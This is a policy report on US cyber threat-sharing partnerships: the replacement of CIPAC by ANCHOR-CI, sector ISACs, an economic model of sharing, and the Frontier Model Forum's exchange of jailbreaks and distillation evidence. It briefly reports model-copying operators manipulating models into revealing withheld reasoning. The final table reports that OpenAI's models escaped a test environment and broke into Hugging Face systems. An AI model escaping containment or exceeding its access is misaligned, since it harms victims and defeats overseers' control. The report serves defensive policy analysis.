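Activities that clearly needed CIPAC stopped, while most others continued, sometimes more slowly. We would expect this pattern if the legal framework mattered for joint planning but not for one-way warnings. Communications companies also paused joint research on using AI to analyze threats.

The clearest case is the oil and gas companies, which refused to give the government the products of their cybersecurity working groups until they had CIPAC's protections back. Staff cuts at CISA cannot easily explain the refusal, because the companies made the decision and cited the missing protections. But they also wanted DHS to replace CIPAC quickly, which gave them some incentive to emphasize the damage.

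Other causes explain at least part of the decline elsewhere. The health sector's security chief said the sector's regular meetings ended when the administration changed, not when CIPAC closed. EPA and CISA had canceled meetings with state water officials around the same time. Travel restrictions kept federal employees away from industry events, and some companies no longer knew whom to call.

No public count of council meetings or company attendance appears to exist for the 16 months. An archived CISA list provides a partial baseline, showing that a working group on industrial control systems met 12 times between May 31 and December 2, 2024. The December meeting is the last listed, so the group may have stopped meeting before DHS closed CIPAC. CIPAC's charter had required CISA to record who attended each meeting and what they discussed, but this record-keeping ended with the closure, so it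 could not show how far attendance fell.

Companies still had other places to talk to the government. *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, an opinion piece by a former CISA official in CyberScoop, lists the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and an Energy Department threat center. It argues that none of them replaced the councils as a steady forum for working out how to help infrastructure owners.

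#### Predictions made at the time

Within two weeks of the closure, Axios' *Cyber council's demise shakes public-private sector trust* (2025) reported that experts feared it would weaken intelligence sharing and leave infrastructure more vulnerable. Judging by what the oil and gas companies did, the experts were at least partly right about intelligence sharing. Greater vulnerability remains a prediction, because none of the accounts identifies an attack that succeeded, or did more damage, because the councils could not meet.

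Industry representatives also warned Cybersecurity Dive that the government might respond poorly to a major attack on hospitals or water systems. They based this warning as much on staffing and lost contacts as on the law.

### How ANCHOR-CI works

On July 1, 2026, DHS established the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). The plan had taken shape by the start of the year, but turmoil in the department's leadership delayed it, according to Smart Cities Dive. The new framework resembles the old one in most respects.

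| Feature | CIPAC | ANCHOR-CI |
|---|---|---|
| Councils | Paired sector councils and cross-sector councils | The same, plus industry and regional councils |
| Choice of private members | Sector councils chose their own; the lead agency confirmed each year that they were balanced | CISA's director approves members and can add or remove them |
| Meetings | Normally closed to the public | Closed to the public |
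| Public notice | CISA posted agendas, except in emergencies | CISA must post agendas |
| Open-meeting law | Exempt | Exempt |
| Term | Two years, renewable | Two years, renewable |

The existing sector councils remain. Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*, still describes them as self-organized and self-governed, though that is harder to reconcile with CISA's new power over their members. The industry councils are for businesses that span several sectors or fit none of them. The regional councils reflect the administration's wish to move more responsibility to states and localities, and they must include infrastructure owners in rural areas.

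The replacement differs less from CIPAC than some early commentary suggested. CIPAC was also exempt from open-meeting rules, though CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* presented the exemption as a key change. CIPAC's charter also had to be renewed every two years, though a WaterISAC official expressed concern about the replacement's limited term.

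#### CISA's control over membership

The most important change is that CISA now decides who belongs. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) argues that this could let the agency bring people together faster than if it waited for an industry to agree. The change could also help with the stagnant membership and the rules keeping newcomers out, which the former CISA official saw as weaknesses of the old councils.

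The gain in speed may be small because, under the 2022 charter, a lead agency could already set up a working group for an urgent threat, chair it alone and choose its members.

The CISA director's control over membership could also discourage participation. A trade association may be less willing to criticize CISA if the director can remove it from the council, and companies may wonder why a competitor got a seat. FDD recommended that CISA publish eligibility rules, let sectors nominate their own representatives and explain its decisions. CISA has struggled with membership before, in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative.

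#### The dispute over legal protection

Industry's main objection is that ANCHOR-CI lacks liability protection. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of the Health-ISAC, told Smart Cities Dive that executives had relied on CIPAC's legal protections to speak candidly about vulnerabilities. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* adds that CIPAC had protected executives from antitrust and regulatory exposure. But FDD concluded that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections.

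FDD's reading fits the documents better. ANCHOR-CI keeps the exemption that CIPAC's charter provided, and the 2022 charter had no liability clause for DHS to drop. But industry's underlying complaint still deserves an answer, because the exemption never removed the risk that a company could be sued for speaking candidly. Removing that risk would probably require Congress to pass a law, as it did for cyber threat data in 2015, because a DHS notice would not be enough.

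DHS has not publicly answered the objection. In January the former official told CyberScoop that liability was one of the last unresolved issues. At the launch, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin called the framework "a game changer", and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, said it would ensure that partners' needs were met. Neither statement mentions liability. If executives believe they have lost a protection, DHS could help by explaining what CIPAC covered and which existing laws protect what companies say in the new councils.

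By contrast, BSA, a trade group for software companies, praised the framework and expected it to speed up sharing. No public figures yet show how many of the new councils have met or whether the oil and gas industry has resumed sharing its working groups' findings.

### The lapse of the 2015 sharing act

While companies waited for a replacement for CIPAC, they also temporarily lost their protection under the 2015 sharing act, which Congress let expire in September 2025. A funding bill later that fall revived the act until January 30, 2026, and in January the House included an extension to September 30 in its spending package, according to FDD's *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026).

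By November another stopgap was keeping the act in force. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the stopgap would expire on December 11 and that 35 industry groups were pressing Congress to use the annual defense bill to extend the act's protections through 2035. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so the protections would lapse again within days unless lawmakers acted.

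The act covers data such as threat indicators rather than group discussions, so a bank could still report a malicious internet address to CISA under the act after CIPAC closed. Between the act's expiry and its revival, companies had neither the act's protections nor CIPAC.

Before the 2025 lapse, experts warned that sharing would stop. Some companies said they would continue, and others declined to say. No published data appear to show whether companies kept sharing. The DHS inspector general's annual figures for Automated Indicator Sharing end in 2024, before CIPAC's closure and the lapse.

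CISA could find out whether companies kept sharing during the gap in protection by comparing its monthly records from before, during and after it. The number of companies that sent anything would be more informative than the number of indicators, which one large contributor can distort. A steady number of companies would suggest that they were willing to share for a few weeks without protection, perhaps because they expected Congress to restore it. It would not show whether they would keep sharing if the protection ended for good.

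### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

In February 2026, a group of large companies including JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard, AT&T and Berkshire Hathaway Energy launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure without waiting for DHS. The nonprofit, which Cybersecurity Dive profiled in May, grew out of an older working group of energy, finance and telecommunications executives. Its leaders said they had long wanted more planning across sectors, and that the government's retreat made this more urgent.

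The alliance's plan for its first 18 months has four parts:

- It will study what the sectors depend on in common, such as GPS satellites and undersea cables.
- It will write a procedure for a national emergency that hits several sectors at once, including who makes the key decisions.
- Its members will help the government act against hostile hackers, partly by sharing more information.
- It will advise policymakers on laws and regulations.

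The alliance is evidence that some companies value coordination enough to organize it themselves. They did not need CIPAC for the first two parts of the plan, because companies could always meet without officials. The third part is harder. Brian Harrell, a former CISA official, pointed out that such groups lack access to government intelligence. He also said they lack the antitrust immunity companies once had, although CIPAC's charter did not provide any.

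The alliance's leaders want members with the resources to contribute to its projects, and they plan to consult small utilities rather than enroll them widely. In September the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced that it was expanding its membership and involving more chief executives. Its founders can afford their own security teams and commercial threat data, so they can replace CISA contacts more easily than the small water utilities that told Cybersecurity Dive's sources they had lost theirs.

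## Why partnerships worked better in some sectors than in others

The finance, electricity and water sectors have worked under the same national plans since 2006, and each has a sector coordinating council and an ISAC. Finance and electricity have a reputation for strong partnerships, while the water partnership has struggled to reach most utilities. GAO's original explanation (uniformity, earlier cooperation, regulation and economic stake) fits this pattern. Those traits tend to occur together, but comparing the three sectors helps to separate some of them.

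| | Finance | Electricity | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and size of firms | Several thousand banks and credit unions, dominated by a few giants | A few thousand utilities, from large companies to small cooperatives | Nearly 49,500 community systems, most of them tiny |
| Money for security | Plentiful at the largest banks | Many utilities can recover the cost from customers | Scarce outside the large systems |
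| Earlier cooperation | Decades of dealing with regulators; an ISAC since 1999 | Decades of joint work to keep the grid running | Mostly separate local utilities |
| Shared losses from an attack | High, because banks pay and lend to each other | High on the transmission network | Usually confined to one community |
| Rivalry | Strong | Limited, since most local utilities are monopolies | Almost none |
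| Cybersecurity regulator | Several | Yes, for the interconnected grid | Only limited powers |

### Size, money and shared losses

Most water utilities are small, but larger ones serve most customers. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) reports that 81 percent of community systems serve 3,300 people or fewer and together supply only 7 percent of customers. Systems that serve 10,000 or more people make up less than a tenth of the total but supply 84 percent of customers. A partnership could therefore protect most Americans' water by working with a few thousand utilities, but it would miss tens of thousands of towns.

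Those towns have little to spend. A small utility that puts money into security may have to delay replacing a pipe or meeting a clean-water rule, GAO told Congress in May 2026. Federal grants have been modest. Scott Dewhirst, a manager at Fairfax Water in Virginia, testified for the large public utilities in February 2026 (*Testimony of Scott Dewhirst*) that Congress had authorized $75 million a year for two programs covering both cyberattacks and natural hazards, but had appropriated very little of it. EPA had opened the first $9.5 million of one program to applicants only the previous fall.

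Banks have more money and a stronger reason to care about each other's defenses. If a large bank can't make payments, the banks expecting the money may run short too, a danger that bank executives can easily understand. Using a simulation, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2020 that a one-day attack on one of the five largest US banks would affect 38 percent of the country's financial institutions, according to Future Nexus, a finance website.

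The electricity transmission network is similar, since an attack on it could affect several states. Water systems generally don't connect to each other, so a utility in Ohio loses nothing when hackers shut down one in Texas. The Ohio utility could still learn from the attack, but it has less reason to pay for the Texas utility's protection.

### Regulators

Several federal and state regulators examine banks' security. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-wide standards body overseen by a federal commission, writes mandatory cybersecurity rules for the interconnected electric grid. These rules do not cover many local distribution systems.

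EPA regulates drinking water but has much weaker powers over cybersecurity. Community systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and certify to EPA that they have done so. They don't have to meet any particular security standard or show EPA the assessment. EPA said in 2024 that more than 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic parts of these requirements, although inspectors may have chosen systems they already suspected.

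In March 2023 EPA tried to make states check the security of control systems during routine inspections. Opponents went to court, arguing that the agency had exceeded its authority, and EPA withdrew the requirement that October. It has since told GAO that its legal powers have critical gaps.

Some of the water industry now wants stronger rules. After hackers attacked water systems in at least seven states in July 2026, NAWC (2026), which represents private water companies, blamed the lack of uniform standards and asked Congress to authorize a water standards organization. Dewhirst's association supports exploring one modeled on NERC. The companies NAWC represents have an interest in new rules, because more than 90 percent of them already have comprehensive security plans and would probably find the rules easier to meet than small public utilities would. But the request is still unusual, because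 industry groups had mostly defended voluntary arrangements for two decades.

### What the three centers do and whom they reach

#### Water

About 680 water and wastewater systems belonged to WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing center, in February 2026. Dewhirst, who sits on its board, put this at roughly 1 percent of the sector. The share is about 0.4 percent using GAO's total of nearly 170,000 systems, which includes places such as schools and campgrounds with their own water supply.

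The center reaches a much larger share of the population. WaterISAC (2024) estimated that its 600 members at the time, more than 70 percent of them utilities, served 231 million people, or nearly 70 percent of Americans. That may be somewhat too high if it double-counts people whose local utility buys water from a larger member. Still, both figures can be roughly right, because large utilities join and small ones mostly don't.

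Small utilities stay out of WaterISAC for reasons besides price. The smallest pay $125 a year, while the largest pay up to $11,800, and the center has been offering a free year's membership to many rural utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. A part-time operator may not know the center exists, or may have no time to read its alerts and nobody to act on them. The center also has little money for recruiting because it gets no federal or state grants.

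WaterISAC issues hundreds of advisories a year, analyzes incidents that utilities report and gives briefings. It also helped Arkansas City, Kansas, and Boston's water commission deal with ransomware. As an example of its speed, Dewhirst says that in January 2025 it told members about flaws in a piece of network software within 24 hours of an advisory from CISA and the FBI. This is less impressive because a utility that read the federal advisory would have known sooner, though a busy one may have noticed only the version written for water systems.

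The results are hard to judge. About 14 percent of the utilities that answered WaterISAC's survey reported a cyber incident in the year to March 2025, up from 11.5 percent a year earlier. The rise may reflect better detection or a different group of respondents. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate committee that heard Dewhirst, said better data was needed on how often such attacks happen and how serious they are (Willson, 2026, *Water utilities brief Congress on uptick in AI-driven cyberattacks*).

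In 2024, EPA's inspector general assessed 1,062 drinking water systems, each serving at least 50,000 people, and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97 of them. Many of these systems probably belong to WaterISAC. Without naming any utility, WaterISAC could match the results with its membership list to see whether members had fewer weaknesses than non-members of similar size. The comparison wouldn't prove that membership caused any difference, but it would be better evidence than anything now public.

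The July attacks did lead some utilities to look for help. The Water Watch Center, a new service for water utilities, opened in August, and more than 100 systems had contacted it by late November (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). That response was quick for the sector, but it came from about 0.2 percent of community systems.

#### Finance

FS-ISAC, the financial sector's information-sharing center, passes threat reports among its members and runs exercises. There appears to be no reliable public figure for the share of American banks that belong, and the total membership doesn't directly show it because FS-ISAC has members in many countries. FS-ISAC argues that sharing makes attacks more expensive, because a hacker's methods stop working once one victim has warned the others, and makes defense cheaper. The argument is plausible, but FS-ISAC has an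 interest in making it because it sells memberships.

The largest banks also wanted a more selective group. In 2016 eight of them set up the Financial Systemic Analysis and Resilience Center, which studied threats that could disrupt the whole financial system. It later admitted energy companies and changed its name. Because the group was small, banks could discuss weaknesses they would hesitate to describe to thousands of FS-ISAC members. Each participant also had enough at stake to assign skilled people to the work.

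The center also gave the US military's Cyber Command data on threats to banks, including indicators of malicious software, under a confidential pilot called Project Indigo. It removed identifying details first. *Inside 'Project Indigo,' the quiet info-sharing program* (Bing 2018) revealed the arrangement. This is good evidence that information flowed from companies to the government, which has been rare in other partnerships. There appear to be no public figures showing whether the pilot helped stop an attack.

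This kind of cooperation has limits even among rich companies. A bank with large operations abroad may not want to look like an arm of the US military, and officials may hesitate to share secrets with it. The Carnegie Endowment's *The National Security Implications of Cyber Attacks Against the Financial Sector* identifies these concerns as an obstacle to working more closely with the most critical financial firms.

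The best independent assessment of the finance partnership is *Cooperation amidst competition* (2021), by Atkins and Lawson, two political scientists at MIT. They used public documents and interviews with people closely involved in the partnership. They noted that finance is often held up as a model for other sectors but found that "considerable gaps remain". Their study explains how the partnership developed but doesn't measure whether it reduced break-ins at banks.

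#### Electricity

NERC, which enforces the grid's security rules, also runs the electricity ISAC. It keeps the two jobs separate so that a utility can report a problem without giving the enforcement staff evidence against itself. Like FS-ISAC, the center has members outside the United States, and there appears to be no reliable figure for the US share.

Its most distinctive service is the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program, which it manages with the Energy Department. Each participating utility installs a sensor that records data about traffic between its network and the internet. Analysts at a department laboratory compare the data with government intelligence, some of it classified, and warn the utility if they find something suspicious. The center can then alert other utilities without naming the first one.

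The sensors avoid several problems that other programs faced. Nobody at the utility has to recognize an attack before sharing information about it, and analysts can check the utility's traffic against secret reports without its engineers needing clearances. But utilities pay to take part, which favors large ones. A sensor at the edge of a network can also miss an intruder who is already inside and rarely communicates out.

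Analysts could learn a great deal about this program's security gains by counting how often they found an intruder the utility had missed and tracking how quickly the utility then removed it. No public evaluation appears to give those figures. Belonging to a well-organized sector does not guarantee safety, since hackers linked to China spent about ten months inside a combined electric and water utility in Massachusetts before anyone found them.

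### Why companies share or stay silent

The most direct evidence on why the sectors differ comes from *An Improvised Patchwork* (Atkins and Lawson, 2021), a study of the wider US system that drew on interviews with more than 40 policymakers and senior managers. It concluded that the main predictors of success were how seriously cyberattacks threatened firms' operations and how much pressure regulators put on those firms. It also found that an agency works better with industry if it has a long relationship with the sector, technical expertise and money to help.

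The water sector suggests that a threat alone isn't enough to make utilities join a partnership. Hackers have been tampering with water systems for years. In January 2024, a Russian group claimed responsibility for making a storage tank overflow in a small Texas town. Yet most utilities didn't join WaterISAC. Perhaps small utilities doubt that anyone will attack them, or they see the danger but can't afford to respond.

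Madeline Carr, a scholar of international relations, offered a more basic explanation in a 2016 article on American and British cybersecurity strategies. She argued that governments and companies expect different things from these partnerships. Governments treat private infrastructure as part of national security but are reluctant to take charge of securing it. Companies will protect their own business but don't accept responsibility or liability for national security. Each side can then describe the work as shared while leaving the most expensive part to the other.

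Carr's argument fits the water sector well, but it applies equally to banks and power companies, which have done better. Regulation may explain the difference, because bank examiners settle at least some of who is responsible for what.

#### Two economic models

Economists have also studied why companies would share security information. In a 2003 model by Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn, a company that learns from others can reach the same level of security for less money, but it is then tempted to rely on their spending and cut its own. If every company does this, the group may spend too little on security. Sharing can therefore improve security or weaken it, and companies need some outside incentive to keep contributing.

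Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added customers and competition. Two firms each decide how much to invest in security and what fraction of their security information to share, then set their prices. Firm *i* sells

qᵢ = aᵢ − b₁pᵢ + b₂pⱼ + Bᵢ

where pᵢ is its own price, pⱼ is its rival's price and aᵢ is its basic demand. Bᵢ is the change in demand that results from both firms' security decisions. It can be positive, because customers prefer secure products, but a leak about a firm's break-ins would reduce it. The number b₂ measures how easily customers can switch. It is zero for two local monopolies and equals b₁ if the products are identical.

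In this model, sharing and investment reinforce each other, and when one firm does more of either, so does the other. Sharing is worth more to larger firms. It is also worth more when customers can switch easily, even though the firms are then closer rivals, because better security brings both firms more customers and weakens price competition between them. Firms gain from weaker price competition partly at customers' expense, which is one reason antitrust lawyers worry about rivals meeting in private.

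The prediction about large firms matches the water sector, where big utilities join WaterISAC and small ones don't. The prediction about rivalry is harder to confirm. Banks compete and share information, as the model predicts, but electric utilities also share a good deal, although most have no local rival. Water utilities rarely have local rivals either, so something else must explain why the two sectors' partnerships differ. The model also assumes that customers notice and reward good security, which is doubtful for a water utility whose customers have no other supplier. The model at least suggests that rivalry need not rule out sharing in an industry such as frontier AI, where a few large companies compete hard.

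Gal-Or and Ghose also found that firms left to themselves would share less security information than is best for society. A government that wanted them to share enough would have to offer additional incentives.

### A numerical example

To see why sharing can last in one group and collapse in another, suppose six firms meet every month. A firm that shares what it has learned loses 3 units of value in staff time and legal risk, and each of the other five gains 1 unit.

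If all six firms share, each receives 5 and loses 3, for a net gain of 2. A firm that stays silent while the others share still receives 5 but loses nothing. In any single month, a firm does better by 3 if it stays silent, whatever the other firms do. If every firm reasons this way, none of them shares and they all get zero.

The prospect of future meetings can change this. Let δ be the value a firm places on the next month compared with the present one, so that δ = 0.9 means a gain next month is worth 90 percent as much as the same gain today. Suppose also that if anyone stays silent, all sharing ends from the next month. A firm that always shares gets

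2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 ÷ (1 − δ)

while a firm that stays silent gets 5 once and then nothing. Sharing is at least as good if 2 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5, which means δ must be 0.6 or more.

If the others take two months to notice, the silent firm gets 5 + 5δ. It will share only if δ² is at least 0.6, so δ must be about 0.77 or more. Slow detection makes sharing harder to sustain because the firm gets free information for longer before it loses anything.

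The same calculation shows the effect of other changes:

| Change to the example | Minimum δ for sharing to last |
|---|---|
| None | 0.60 |
| Silence goes unnoticed for two months | 0.77 |
| Legal fears raise the cost of sharing from 3 to 4 | 0.80 |
| One firm leaves, so five remain | 0.75 |
| A firm saves itself 1 by warning the others, because their losses would spread to it | 0.40 |
| A security vendor already supplies half the information | Sharing never pays |

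In the last case, each firm would receive new information worth only 2.5 at a cost of 3. The large defense contractors in NSA's 2011 pilot were in much the same position. The row on spreading losses resembles finance, where a bank that warns another bank may be protecting money the other bank owes it.

Most companies value next month's gains nearly as much as this month's, so impatience alone would rarely push the discount factor δ below 0.6, but doubt about whether the group will survive could. A firm that sees a 50% chance of the meetings ending before next month should discount the next round's value by at least half. Short extensions of the 2015 sharing act may discourage sharing by creating similar doubt, even while the act remains in force.

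Ending all sharing is also a harsher punishment than the group needs, because the other five could expel the silent firm and still gain 1 each. But if the group lost two members, the remaining four would only break even, so a small group can be fragile even though it is easier to watch.

#### What the example leaves out

Real firms differ in how much they can share. A large bank sees many more attacks than a small one, and a rural water utility may have nothing to report, so its silence doesn't mean it is cheating. For such a utility, the partnership works more like a public service than an exchange. Warning it costs the large utilities almost nothing extra, so expelling it would make the country less safe without saving much money.

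The example also treats sharing as all or nothing. A firm can attend every meeting but contribute only stale or obvious information, and the others may take years to notice. The electricity sector's network sensors reduce this problem because they send data automatically, and analysts can tell when one stops.

Several other things could change the result. Commercial rivals might use what they learn to win customers, while friendships between security staff might keep them sharing information even when staying silent would serve their firms better. The example also leaves out the government, which can add information that no firm has, protect firms from lawsuits or order them to report. The numbers are invented to show how the incentives interact, and they don't measure how large those incentives are in any real sector.

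### The factors and the evidence for them

The table rates how well the evidence supports each factor as an explanation for stronger participation and information sharing. None of this is strong evidence that any of the factors reduces successful attacks.

| Factor | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Large firms, or few of them | WaterISAC reaches about 1 percent of systems but most of the population; the Gal-Or and Ghose model predicts that large firms gain more | Fairly strong |
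| Money and skilled staff | Small water utilities stay out even when membership is cheap or free; small contractors could not use classified signatures | Moderate |
| Earlier cooperation and trust | Participants told GAO this repeatedly, and Atkins and Lawson's interviews agree | Moderate; mostly participants' own accounts |
| Serious threat to a firm's operations | One of Atkins and Lawson's two main predictors; some water utilities sought help after the July 2026 attacks | Moderate; not enough without money and staff |
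| Losses that spread between firms | Finance and the grid share more risk than water does; the numerical example shows why this matters | Weak to moderate |
| Rivalry | Economic theory predicts that it can help; electricity and water have little of it but differ greatly | Weak, and the direction is unclear |
| Pressure from a regulator | The other main predictor in Atkins and Lawson; finance and electricity have it, and water mostly lacks it | Moderate; hard to separate from other factors |
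| A capable lead agency | Atkins and Lawson's interviews; the Energy Department's long relationship with utilities | Moderate |
| Quick detection of firms that don't contribute | Theory only | Weak |

The effect of regulation is the hardest to isolate. Finance and electricity, the two stronger sectors, both have regulators that can impose security requirements, so their record doesn't show what voluntary effort could have achieved alone. A regulator may force a company to hire security staff, who then make good use of an ISAC. Companies may also cooperate voluntarily to avoid stricter rules, in which case the partnership depends on the threat of regulation. But regulation can also discourage sharing if companies fear that an honest report will lead to a fine.

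Researchers could separate some of these effects in the water sector by comparing utilities that serve just over 3,300 people with those that serve just under. Federal law requires only the larger ones to assess their cyber risks, and the two groups are otherwise likely to be very similar. The comparison could cover WaterISAC membership and known security flaws. WaterISAC's lowest dues also rise at the 3,300 line, from $125 to $325 for a utility that supplies only drinking water, which should make utilities above it slightly less likely to join. If more of them joined anyway, that would be good evidence that even a light legal requirement encourages voluntary participation.

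## Threat sharing among frontier AI developers and the proposed AI center

Six of the largest American AI developers already share some security information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. In July 2025 the White House called for a federal center to share information about AI threats. The center does not appear to have opened, and several groups have proposed alternatives.

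### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

On March 28, 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed a voluntary agreement to share information with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three subjects:

- Flaws in models. One example is a jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets around a model's safeguards.
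- Threats from people trying to manipulate a model or gain unauthorized access to it, including who they are and how they work.
- Capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

ISAC members mainly warn each other about attackers and weak points. Under this agreement, a developer can also warn its rivals about what its own product can do.

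The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which a company can use the information it receives, all related to safety or security. A company that learns of a rival's jailbreak could test it on its own models, repair any that fail, and create training examples to close the gap. Using the jailbreak in an advertisement about the rival's weak safeguards would presumably break the agreement.

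The Forum has not published the agreement, so outsiders know only part of what happens to a report. Suppose Anthropic finds a jailbreak that gets its model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Anthropic can send the details through the Forum's private channel, which the Forum's executive director described to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Safety researchers at the other companies can then check whether their own models have the same weakness. The Forum does not appear to have said whether Anthropic could choose which rivals receive the report, or how quickly those rivals would have to act.

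It is also unclear whether or how the Forum enforces the agreement, as a contributor to an online discussion pointed out (*The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*). Without enforcement, a member could receive other members' information without sharing its own.

#### What the members have shared

The Forum began by sharing material that companies were already publishing. It told researchers at other member companies about jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models.

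By February 2026 members had shared information on all three subjects, including collections of jailbreaks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, requests that could come from either a legitimate researcher or an attacker.

In May the Frontier Model Forum reported that the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe any of these improvements or give the number of reports. Members could measure the benefit much as Carnegie Mellon did for defense contractors in 2011, by counting how many of the jailbreaks they received were new to them, worked on their own models and led to a fix.

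According to Lawfare, every major American developer except Elon Musk's xAI belongs to the Forum, which cannot require anyone to join and has no government oversight. In February the Forum planned to test sharing with frontier developers that were not members. In May it was still exploring how to share with the government, although many developers have their own voluntary channels to federal agencies.

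#### The copying of models through their outputs

The only specific use of the agreement that journalists have reported appears to be against distillation, in which a company trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Distillation has many legitimate uses, but developers object when a competitor does it on a large scale in violation of their terms of service. Meserole told Congress that the student can gain the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

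In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect these attempts, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Five months later, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of sending millions of requests to American models since at least late 2024. The Chinese companies spread the requests across several developers, cloud services and resellers so that none of these would see the whole campaign. The agencies urged American companies to compare what they were seeing.

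Sharing evidence helps because signs of misuse that are weak at one company can be strong when combined with those from others. Suppose one customer's activity at each of three developers is 1.5 standard deviations above normal, a level that about 1 in 15 innocent customers would reach. If the three results are independent, the combined score is (1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5) ÷ √3, or about 2.6, which only about 1 in 210 innocent customers would reach. The developers would still want more evidence before cutting anyone off. They would also have to know that the three accounts belonged to the same customer, and some resellers automatically hide that information.

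The Forum's membership suits this work fairly well because Amazon, Google and Microsoft both develop models and run large cloud services. But the federal agencies also want resellers to take part, and they list xAI's Grok among the copied models.

There is no public evidence that the sharing has reduced copying. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign that began by early July 2026, three months after Bloomberg's report. The operators manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing internal reasoning that the company withholds from users. The copying might have been worse without the Forum. Counting the accounts that one developer blocked because of another's tip would help show whether the sharing made a difference.

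Distillation is also an unusually easy problem to cooperate on, because all three companies lose from it and the culprits are foreign competitors. A developer has less reason to tell its rivals that an unreleased model has a dangerous new capability, since that would reveal how advanced its research is. The reported sharing on distillation is therefore only weak evidence that members are open about capabilities.

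The law may also discourage sharing. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies can share under antitrust and export control law, especially about distillation. Competitors that share information about customers and then stop serving them could be accused of an illegal boycott. The 2015 sharing act protects companies that exchange cyber threat indicators, but a jailbreak or a suspicious pattern of paid use may not count as one.

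### CISA's playbook for AI incidents

Two months before the Forum's announcement, CISA had offered AI companies a way to share information with the government. CISA's voluntary *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025), written for members of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, explains how to report incidents and flaws involving AI systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Playbook to Boost AI Cybersecurity Collaboration*, companies can also report suspicious behavior.

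When a report arrives, CISA checks it, removes identifying details and adds context from other sources. It can then pass the information to companies, other agencies, state and local governments, and foreign partners. How widely the information can be shared depends on its marking under the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard set of labels for sensitive information. A document marked "clear", for example, can go to anyone.

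This route could reach organizations that the Forum leaves out. If someone tricked a hospital's AI system into revealing patient records, the hospital could report it, and CISA could warn other hospitals that use the same product. But the collaborative needs people who can analyze such reports, and it lost most of its support staff within months of the playbook's release. The number of AI reports it has received does not appear to be public.

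### The federal AI center, from July 2025 to late 2026

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. DHS would set it up with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an infrastructure sector.

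Six months later the government was still choosing a design, though the Forum's members had already been sharing information for most of a year. On February 3, 2026, Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity work, told reporters that a draft memo with "a couple of different options" was circulating among agencies. He did not know when the center would open, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials did not want to duplicate private groups, and Andersen hoped the right design would keep companies from later feeling the need for "a separate, parallel group".

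The government does not appear to have announced the center's launch by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan. It has not publicly canceled the center either, but the White House may have turned its attention elsewhere. In October Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and infrastructure operators, with no visible role for CISA. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

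In November, the task force was still discussing how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Members also discussed standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information, but adopted none.

#### What the center would cover

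The plan called for sharing "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across the infrastructure sectors. That phrase could refer to several kinds of incident, and different people need to know about each kind.

| Kind of incident | Example | Who most needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on an AI company | A foreign government tries to steal model weights | Other developers, cloud companies and intelligence agencies |
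| Attack that uses AI | Malicious software asks a commercial model to write new code during a break-in | Infrastructure operators, and the developer of the model |
| Harmful action by an AI system without a human attacker | In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | The victim, and other developers running similar tests |

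Cybersecurity Dive expected the center to cover at least the first two. AI companies would exchange information and brief the government, which could then warn businesses about new kinds of phishing, malicious software and flaws in models.

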